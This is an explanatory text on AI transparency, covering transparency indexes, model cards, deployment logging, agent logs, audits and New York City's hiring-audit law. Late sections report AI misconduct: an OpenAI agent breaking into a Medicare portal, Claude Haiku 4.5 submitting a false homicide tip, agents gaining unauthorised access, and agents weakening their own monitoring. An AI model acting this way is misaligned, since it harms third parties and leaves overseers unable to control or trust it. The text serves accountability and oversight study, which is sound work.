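The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies instead of individual cards. Researchers from Stanford and other American universities have published it since 2023. It covers developers of foundation models, which are large models that other people adapt to many purposes. Each company gets one point for every indicator it satisfies, out of 100. In the current edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its use and effects. One indicator, for example, is whether the developer discloses the overlap between its training and test data.

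For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies, seven of which sent reports on their flagship models. The researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could respond to their draft scores, and their corrections and new disclosures raised the average by nearly ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering.

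The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100 in December 2025, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A developer earns a point for publishing a test result even if the result is bad, so IBM's score doesn't mean its model is the safest.

The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable because both the indicators and the companies changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. For example, a description as vague as "text generation" no longer counts as disclosing a model's capabilities. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), four companies were new to the Index, including DeepSeek, which scored 32, Alibaba, which scored 26, and the two companies that scored 14. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about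 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall since 2024.

There is still some evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to send reports, down from 74%. But the comparison does not support a claim as confident as the title of Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), or the statement in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that transparency fell in 2025. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest and was still in use in October 2026, when *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied 24 of its indicators to a series of language model releases.

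Other scorecards give very different results. Mamirov and colleagues rate xAI at about 80%. Their scheme gives 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks, while the Index covers data, computing power, usage and company policy in much more detail. Their scores also come from three language models that vote on whether public documents cover each topic, without asking the company anything.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the EU's AI Act. The average score is 64%. The larger Apertus model, whose developers had the Act in mind from the start, scores highest, with 38 out of 42. A buyer should look at a scorecard's questions before its ranking. A hospital, for example, cares a great deal about results by patient group but hardly at all about whether the developer publishes an organisation chart, which earns a point in the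 Index.

### Generic, outdated and flattering descriptions

A model card can have text in every section and still tell users little. In the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the completed limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model is not for clinical diagnosis, but only about half discussed a limit of the data, and about half a limit of the model. Of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 appear to be template text that model-building tools generated automatically.

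*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the safety terms in a model card depend more on who developed the model than on its popularity or technical characteristics. This suggests that many developers reuse a house style instead of writing about the particular model. A hospital can act on a specific result, such as "caught 9 of 15 urgent cases at hospital C", more easily than on "performance may vary between sites", which is true of almost any medical model.

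The same paper criticizes cards for often omitting the influence of other AI systems. A model trained on another model's answers may inherit its faults, and users who don't know about that training have no reason to look for them.

Cards also fall behind the models they describe. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, the first version of a model that detects abusive comments did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth treated different groups much more evenly. A reader with the wrong version's card would be badly misinformed. Yet Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely update a model's documentation, even after major changes to the model.

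*Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine AI providers on how well they disclose changes to models already in use. They averaged 44% of the 37 available points, ranging from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The paper also examined seven companies that run other developers' models. Their main weakness was that they did not fully disclose changes made by the original developer or quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. A hosted model may therefore behave differently from the one described in the card, even under the same name. The X-ray company could prevent the simplest version of this problem by making its release software reject any new weights that lack a card for the same version.

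Accurate facts can also mislead if the developer picks only the favourable ones. Meta's card for Llama 4 lists location-based greenhouse gas emissions from training of 1,999 tons, and zero after counting the company's clean energy purchases. A reader who saw only the zero would get a very different impression. The companies in the Index show a similar preference for good news. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. None adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data, and doing so might have made their scores look less impressive.

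Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness depends on the integrity of its creator, and doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results. Arnold and colleagues wanted common rules for measures and test conditions, so that suppliers could not choose the tests that made them look best. Even with such rules, a reader would still have to trust that the supplier ran the tests properly.

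### One document or several, and who should see them

Information about a model is easier to find and keep up to date when it is in a single document. Mamirov and colleagues found information about AI models scattered across white papers, code pages, system cards and blog posts. The cards they examined had 947 different section names, including 97 for information about use. They propose a common core of 20 to 30 fields in a format that software can read, so that a buyer could compare fifty models without opening a separate file for each.

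The X-ray company's readers need different documents. A radiologist needs a page, the hospital's engineers need installation details and an auditor needs the whole test report. A short card with links to the longer records suits all of them, provided every document carries the same version number. The company depends on its supplier for information about the language model that summarises letters. Arnold and colleagues expected this and proposed that the maker of a combined service include the FactSheets of its components. They thought pressure from customers would push component makers to supply them.

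The company also has to decide what to publish. It could put the card on its website, show hospitals the results for each scanner under a confidentiality agreement, and keep the full records for regulators. This works best if the public card lists what the restricted documents cover, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping a test confidential or never ran it.

Developers of the most advanced models face a harder version of this choice, since they use some powerful models internally to automate AI research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) identify what developers should disclose about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each category of information. Developers can use the list for both public system cards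 and private reports to regulators.

### Letting a language model write the card

Google Research's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* describes a tool that fills in a model card's measures and graphs from the records of a training run. People then add the intended use, limits and ethical concerns.

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tried using an LLM for two tasks on 48 models from Hugging Face. The easier task was to rearrange an existing card to fit the template of Mitchell and colleagues. The typical card lost 4.5% of its pieces of information. Only 1.9% of the sections contained misplaced text, and the LLM rarely invented details.

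Writing a card from a model's files and any associated paper was the harder task. Of the 48 drafts, 26 were entirely correct, and the faulty ones typically had one inaccurate section. The paper was the most useful source, while configuration files made little difference. The drafts resembled the human-written cards least in sections that call for interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations.

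A hospital needs those sections most. The models in this study were also popular and had long, careful cards, so drafts for obscure models with few files would probably be worse. Newer language models should make fewer mistakes than the one in the study. However, if nobody recorded that the X-ray dataset leaves out images from portable machines, a language model can't include that in its draft. And if the draft includes a guess that the X-ray model is unsuitable for bedridden patients, the company's radiologist still has to check it.

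Automation is easiest to justify when a model would otherwise have no card. At 40 minutes each, cards for the more than 940,000 models that Toma and colleagues found on Hugging Face would take over 600,000 hours of work. A company with one medical product can't use that workload to justify automating the whole card. It can have software copy the figures from the test report, which avoids typing errors, and have the people who made the decisions write about the model's limits.

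### Why developers withhold information

Commercial secrecy is the most common explanation for withholding details about a model. A description of the training data or computing power may help a rival copy it. Under FactSheets, a supplier of software that detects insurance fraud could keep its algorithm secret but name the general type and show sample outputs with explanations. Mitchell and colleagues also did not want model cards to force companies to reveal proprietary training methods.

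Wan and colleagues reply that companies have more choice than they admit. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, and published an estimated cost of $10 million. This shows that a commercial developer can be open, but IBM's model is small and cheap by the standards of the leading laboratories, so what it disclosed is probably worth less to competitors. The reply is stronger against a company that declined to take part on the grounds that such transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to businesses, since the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

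Lawsuits give developers another reason for secrecy. Copyright holders are suing several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A developer that lists its sources may give evidence to its opponents, and one that publishes risks may face claims from customers who are harmed. These concerns are understandable, but they don't give others a good reason to accept secrecy. An author whose book is in the data can't seek payment without knowing it is there, and a hospital can't avoid a risk that the supplier has hidden.

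Security justifies withholding some details, because a precise account of a model's defences could help someone break them or steal its weights. But a developer can describe its precautions in general terms without revealing how to defeat them. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index described their precautions against weight theft this way, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

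Privacy conflicts more directly with good reporting, because a finer breakdown by patient group leaves fewer people in each group. If the X-ray card reported one urgent case among women over 90 at hospital C, a neighbour might work out who she was and learn whether the model had missed her collapsed lung. The company can merge small groups on the public card and show the full breakdown only to hospitals and auditors who have agreed to protect it. It should still publish hospital C's weak overall result, because a total of 15 urgent cases identifies nobody and other hospitals need the warning.

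## Keeping records once the system is in use

Every entry in the X-ray company's model card for version 2 was correct on the day of release, but a year later much of the card could be wrong. One hospital has replaced a scanner, and the new one produces brighter images than any in the training data. Radiologists at another hospital got tired of false alarms and had an engineer raise the cut-off. The company has retrained the model, and the firm that hosts the language model for referral letters has replaced it with a newer one under the same name.

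In *Towards a structured AI development lifecycle for reusable AI products*, Celepija, Lepri and Kazhamiakin divide the life cycle into 15 operations. Five are kinds of monitoring after deployment, covering the model, the incoming data, the surrounding system, and what happens just before and after the model runs. Celepija and colleagues also expect the deployed model to have exactly the settings that the developer tested. A hospital that raises the cut-off no longer meets this requirement.

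### Tying every change to a new version

The company's release software can reject new weights that lack a matching card, but that catches only retraining. The other changes happen at a hospital or a supplier. The company therefore needs a list of changes that oblige someone to update the documents:

| Change | What it makes out of date | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital replaces a scanner | Results by hospital on the model card | Tests the model on the new scanner's images and adds the result |
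| The company retrains the model | Training record, test report and card | Issues all three again for version 2.1 |
| A hospital raises the cut-off | Share of urgent cases caught and of routine images flagged | Recalculates both, and notes who made the change and why |
| Wards start sending images from portable machines | Statement of intended use | Blocks the images, or tests the model on them first |
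| A supplier changes the language model | Test of the letter summaries | Repeats the test on the same 500 letters |

Software can detect some of these changes. Each time the system starts, it can compare hashes of the weights and settings with an approved list and alert the company if they differ. This doesn't work for the hosted language model, because the company never sees its weights. Instead, the company can send the model the same twenty invented letters every night and look for a sudden change in the summaries. Small differences are normal even when the model hasn't changed, so a person has to judge whether a difference matters.

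### A log entry for a missed case

Suppose a hospital installs version 2.1 in May. A week later, a man with a collapsed lung waits almost five hours for a radiologist to look at his X-ray. The hospital's log has this entry:

| Field | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 08:12 | Start of the wait |
| Input | Image code, and a hash of the file in the hospital's archive | Finds the image and confirms that it hasn't changed |
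| Source | Hospital B, scanner 4, fixed machine | Establishes that the case was within the intended use |
| Model | Version 2.1, with a hash of the weights | Leads to the right training record, test report and card |
| Software and settings | Image preparation 1.8, queue software 5.3, cut-off 0.50 | Allows an exact rerun |
| Output | Score 0.31, no flag | Separates a fault in the model from one in the queue software |
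| Human action | Radiologist opened the image at 12:55 and marked it urgent | End of the wait, and the correct answer |
| Errors | None | Makes a crash or an unreadable file unlikely |

The investigator takes the image from the archive, checks its hash and runs version 2.1 on it with the same settings. She gets 0.31 again, so the queue software correctly handled a bad score. She then runs version 2 on the same image and gets 0.74, so the man would have moved up the queue before the update.

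The training record for version 2.1 lists 8,000 new images from a fourth hospital. According to their datasheet, many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs already show a chest drain. The new version may have learned to detect drains, and this man didn't have one yet. She can test this by comparing the model's scores for urgent images with and without drains.

The most damaging omission would be the model version. Suppose the entry said only "X-ray model", and the company had replaced version 2.1 and deleted its weights before anyone looked into the case. The investigator would rerun the current model and might get 0.70. She would know that something had changed since May, but not whether it was the weights or the program that prepares the images. She also couldn't tell which training record to open.

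The letter summaries need a similar entry, with the same prompt and model details as their test record. If an engineer adds "be brief" to the prompt, the summaries may start to leave out symptoms even though the model hasn't changed.

### Setting an alarm

People can use logs to explain a failure and alarms to notice it sooner. The X-ray model is easy to monitor because a radiologist reads every image and supplies the correct answer, usually within hours. If a hospital used the model to remove images from the radiologist's queue, nobody would notice most of its misses.

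Suppose the hospital takes 500 chest X-rays a month, 50 of them urgent. If the model catches 84% of urgent cases, it misses eight in an average month. Chance makes this number vary, with a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.84 × 0.16), or about 2.6.

An alarm set at 14 misses would go off by chance in about 2% of months, or about once every four years. If the share of urgent patients caught fell to 70%, the alarm would have a 67% chance of going off in the first month and an 89% chance within two. By the end of the first month, about seven more urgent patients than usual would have waited.

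A smaller fall is harder to detect. If the share caught dropped to 78%, the same alarm would go off in about 20% of months. Setting the alarm at 12 misses would raise that to 42%, but would produce about one false alarm a year. The hospital has to judge how many false alarms its staff will investigate before they start ignoring them.

The hospital can detect some problems without waiting for a radiologist. The model normally flags about a quarter of all images. If a new scanner raises that to half in one morning, the hospital can switch the model off by lunchtime. It should also check the log against later diagnoses, because a radiologist who sees that the model ranked an image low may look at it less carefully and miss what the model missed.

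### What an agent's log has to add

An AI agent takes actions as well as giving answers, so it needs a longer log. For example, the company might let the language model that summarises letters also search the hospital's records for earlier scans and book new ones. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the model's full input, its output, and each tool call and its result. They also recommend recording retries, failed checks, decisions by guardrails (rules that block or redirect an action) and changes to the agent's stored information.

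They argue that the final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs diverged. In one of their examples, an agent queries a database for "active" records in one run and for "active" or "pending" records in another. If the hospital's agent did this, the radiologist would get a fluent summary either way and couldn't tell from it whether pending scans had been left out, but the logged query would show the omission immediately.

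The log should also record what the agent had permission to do at the time, including its tools, its accounts and the instructions that limited it. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or the rules had a gap, and the two problems need different fixes. Some agents have weakened their own monitoring, as OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, so the company should store the log where the agent can't change it.

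### Two incidents that came to light late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government agency, then entered the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

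The breach happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The company therefore took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it. More monitoring could have helped the company notice the breach sooner, but it could have shortened the reporting delay only by deciding to report sooner.

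In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company found the breach while reviewing earlier activity after another incident in July. It had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, but now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

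For those four weeks, OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government server that the people running it were unaware of. Wanting to get the facts right first is understandable, since a mistaken warning causes needless alarm, but a two-line warning would have let them start work on the weakness, and the details could have followed.

The warning was also delayed after OpenAI sent it. It went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They found it almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The X-ray company could avoid such delays by agreeing on a named contact at each hospital before installation. The Australian government now plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Express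 Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes plans to make reporting compulsory.

The second incident did less damage, but the people affected waited almost as long to hear about it. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

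Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had gone no further. They called the delay "unacceptable".

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the tip alongside other cases and says that they had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That explanation doesn't fit the false tip very well. The model's instructions ruled out logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*,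 2026), so the fault seems to lie at least partly in what the test permitted.

The impact was low partly because of luck, since a more convincing tip might have reached a detective. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### How much to keep, for how long and for whom

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of past runs, so keeping extensive records helped, though the discovery came late. Logging only a random sample can save a company storage and staff time. A 10% sample of the X-ray model's outputs would be enough to estimate how often it flags an image, but would have a 90% chance of leaving out the man with the collapsed lung.

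Searching only part of a full log carries a similar risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

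Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It suggests that it is sensible to run a test that needs few resources on every transcript and a more demanding one only on those the first test picks out. The weakness of this approach is that any incident the first test misses is not reviewed.

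A full log for the X-ray model takes up very little storage. If each entry is a kilobyte and each image is 10 megabytes, 6,000 X-rays a year add 6 megabytes of log entries and 60 gigabytes of images. The hospital already keeps the images in its archive, so the log only has to include their codes and hashes.

Privacy is a better reason than cost to limit a log. A hash doesn't reveal the image, but anyone who has a copy of the image can compute its hash and learn that the patient was in the log. The time and scanner may also identify a patient, and an agent's log may contain whole referral letters. Deleting everything quickly would protect patients from leaks, but it would also destroy evidence they might need. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of the Medicare breach well before mid-August, and even a 90-day limit would have erased the record of the January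 incident that Anthropic found in August.

The X-ray company can keep different parts of its records for different periods. It could keep short entries with codes for as long as a patient may bring a claim, and full letters for perhaps three months, unless an incident requires the hospital to preserve them. The law may set a minimum period, as the EU's AI Act does for logs of high-risk systems.

Access to the log should depend on what each person needs. The company's engineers can work with coded entries, while the hospital keeps the list that connects codes to patients and opens it for an investigator or auditor. Radiologists also need some protection, because the log records each time they override the model and how long each image waited, and a manager could use it to rank them by speed. If radiologists expect that, they may stop marking the model's mistakes, and the alarm will lose the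 correct answers it needs to check the model. The hospital should state in writing who may use the log and for what purpose, and record each time someone opens it.

### The AI Product Passport

Investigating the missed case required going from the log to the training record and then to the datasheet. They may be stored in different places and use different names for the same version. *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (Sinaci, Postaci and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Product Passport, an open-source system that links these documents. The system, developed in a European project on heart failure, combines parts of model cards, FactSheets and PROV-ML, a standard for recording how machine-learning data and models were produced.

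The passport is a database that covers five phases, from defining a study to producing the finished document. Each specialist fills in one part. For example, a data engineer describes the datasets, a data scientist connects them to the model, and another engineer describes the computers it runs on. A software library can also send details of a training run directly from the code. Users choose how much detail to export, so a clinician can get a short document and a regulator a long one. A digital signature can show whether anyone has altered the document.

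The passport would have let the investigator go straight from version 2.1 to its training data, but she would still have needed the hospital's log. For deployment and monitoring, the passport defines only two kinds of record, one for the installed model and one for its hardware and software. Its audit log records who created, changed or deleted passport entries, but not the scores the model gave patients.

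The sample passport is for a model that predicts whether heart failure patients will die within a year. Its entries vary in quality. A cardiologist can act on the warning that the model sometimes overestimates the risk of low-risk patients when a particular heart measurement is missing. Another entry records that the developers applied methods to reduce bias across gender and age groups, but not how well those methods worked.

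There is little evidence that the passport helps anyone. Sinaci and colleagues collected feedback from members of their own project and held live polls at a workshop in Lisbon with 21 people representing clinical, technical and patient perspectives. One poll asked what information a clinician's passport should include, and the team used the responses to simplify the documents. Asking people is a reasonable way to design a form, but it measures only what they say they want. A stronger test would give two groups of investigators the same missed cases, one group with the passport and the other with the usual scattered files, and compare how many causes each group found.

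## Auditing the records and checking claims that cannot be published

An AI Product Passport can be complete and signed but still wrong, because the company supplies every entry. An audit adds a check by someone who did not write the entries. An auditor who only reran the X-ray company's test would confirm its 90% result. To find the data leakage, she also has to compare the patient codes in the training and test sets.

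She needs the company's lists of patient codes for that comparison. Without them, she could measure how well the model does on new patients, but she couldn't explain why it does worse than advertised. Audits therefore depend on good records, and the records themselves need to be audited because their reliability otherwise depends entirely on the people who wrote them.

### An internal audit in five stages

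*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for companies to audit their own systems. A dedicated team of employees carries out the audit before launch, while the company can still change or abandon the product.

| Stage | What the auditors do | What they might do at the X-ray company |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the intended use and ask whom the system could harm | Ask what happens to patients who wait longer because the model moves others ahead of them |
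| Mapping | Find out who made each part, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Learn which engineer split the images and who wrote the queue software |
| Artefact collection | Check that every expected document exists | Obtain the datasheet, training record, test report and model card |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Compare the patient lists, test images without chest drains and feed the queue software an unreadable file |
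| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on remedies | Decide with the engineers what to fix before launch, then write the final report |

The list of possible failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a method that engineers use for aircraft and medical devices. The team asks how each part of the design could fail, then ranks the failures by likelihood and severity. A low score for a collapsed lung is a severe and fairly likely failure, so the auditors should test for it first. Unreadable files are rarer, but one could send an urgent patient to the bottom of the queue. The auditors can check for clumsy sentences in letter summaries later.

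The wording of the auditors' questions matters too. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no items in checklists because people tick them without thinking. If an auditor asked "Did you separate the training and test images?", an engineer would truthfully answer yes. If the auditor asked "How did you separate them?", the engineer would say that a program assigned each image at random, which should alert the auditor to the leakage.

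Documents are often missing or scattered across teams. Raji and colleagues say that auditors can sometimes write the missing ones themselves or make the product team write them. This is better than nothing, but a datasheet written for an auditor two years later may have the same gaps as the one for BookCorpus.

Finally, the auditors gather everything into an "algorithmic design history file". Raji and colleagues took the idea from American rules for medical devices, which at the time required makers to keep a file showing that they had followed the prescribed design procedures. The auditors' file should let a later reader reconstruct important decisions, such as the X-ray company's choice to leave out images from portable machines.

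*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* illustrates the procedure with two invented projects, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse, but doesn't test whether audited products turn out safer. It also acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. An employee who discovers the data leakage a week before launch has to tell her managers that their 90% is really about 84%, and they may prefer to launch anyway. Her discovery may change nothing unless she can report it to someone outside the project who has the power to stop it.

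### Who does the audit and what they can see

Outsiders can also audit a product without the developer's permission. Researchers who did this found that face recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. They could publish what they liked, but they could study only the systems' outputs. Such audits also tend to come after release, when the product may already have harmed people.

A developer can instead commission an outside firm and give it access to internal material. The firm sees much more than an uninvited researcher, but it needs the developer's cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment and can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication. A commissioned audit may therefore be less independent than an uninvited one.

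| Access | What an auditor could establish about the X-ray model | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How many urgent cases it catches among the auditor's own images | What it learned from, and whether every hospital uses the same version |
| Weights | Whether the tested file is the installed one, and which parts of an image affect the score | Which images the company used for training |
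| Training and test records | Whether patients overlap, and whether the company reported all its training runs | Whether the records are complete and genuine |
| Staff | Whether people followed the written procedures, and why they made decisions nobody recorded | Anything that staff don't know or won't say |

An auditor with several kinds of access can use one to check another. If the training record lists five runs and an engineer mentions seven in an interview, the auditor should ask what happened to the other two. They may have crashed, or the company may have left out its worst results.

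Deeper access isn't always more useful. A hospital with 200 urgent cases of its own can learn more about how well the model will work for its patients from the model's outputs on those cases than from a week of interviews. It needs the records and the staff if it wants to know why the results are bad or wants some assurance about the next version.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

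"Independently audited" could mean three weeks of testing or three years of inspections. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers, whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had launched the organisation behind the proposal, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

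| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; outputs from several versions of one system, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in documents | Concealment, and anything outside that system | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months; samples of logs and training data, safety documents and interviews | Careless practice and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
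| 3 | Several years; all models, training data and major decisions | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or the chips | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | New methods of evasion, and unknown weaknesses in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

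Brundage and colleagues describe these costs as loose estimates. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced.

The two lower levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's statements. A level 1 auditor largely accepts what the company says about how it trained and tested the system, while a level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. In a level 1 audit of the X-ray model, the auditor might well accept the statement that the test images were separate from the training images. A level 2 auditor would have a reasonable chance of finding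 the overlap if her sample of the data included patient codes.

An auditor can be right about one part of a company and still mislead readers about the whole. She may examine the best-known product and miss a riskier internal model, or test settings that the company changes a week later. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination, and the stored weights may be easy to steal even if the public product is well protected. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. For example, an audit of the X-ray model at a cut-off of 0.50 should no longer apply at any hospital that raises the cut-off.

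The levels are useful because they make auditors disclose what they had to assume. But the argument for them relies heavily on experience in finance, aviation and other industries, and no study has compared how many faults auditors find at each level. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business if developers adopted the proposal. According to The Decoder, AVERI's funders include one of these organisations, the AI Underwriting Company, and employees of leading AI companies. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but its cost estimates and timetable would be more convincing if they came from completed audits.

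### New York City's compulsory audits

There is better evidence about what happens when a government requires audits. New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that employers may not use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website.

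The central measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 39 of 150 women (26%). The impact ratio for women is 0.26 / 0.30, or about 0.87. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to report a ratio of 0.5 and continue to use the tool.

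For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

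According to the study, nobody can know whether the roughly 95% of employers with missing audits broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could buy the same software, and the law would not cover the one that says it weighs the score equally with an interview. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs a score, and employers don't have to register a tool or explain why they consider it exempt. A missing audit may mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

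Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. The interviews are secondhand evidence, but they are consistent with the suspiciously good published results.

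Published audits can also be hard to find and interpret. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 bias audits in 44 reports. The city appeared to keep no central collection, and some employers or auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. It was often unclear how auditors had pooled data, and many applicants' race or sex was missing.

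Missing data can change the impact ratio substantially. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants had not stated their sex, and the tool rejected them all. If all 50 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 39 of 200, or 19.5%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.87 to 0.65. This is the worst case, but readers could not rule it out from the published table. Gerchick and colleagues found that the impact ratios of many tools could fall below 0.8 after allowing for missing data.

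Two auditors can also examine different things and both comply with the city's rules. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department that enforces the law had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the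 department.

Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department received very few. Misdirected calls may partly explain this, but applicants also can't complain about a tool they were never told about. The department had little technical expertise and did not consistently use the help available from the city's technology office. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, although that forecast concerns the department's work in general.

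The law created a market for auditors and made some information public. Its main fault is that employers decide whether it applies to them, and they have an incentive to decide that it doesn't. A better law would require them to register every tool that scores applicants, explain any exemption they claim, and deposit each audit in a public archive. An inspector could then check the exemptions, and researchers would know how many audits to expect.

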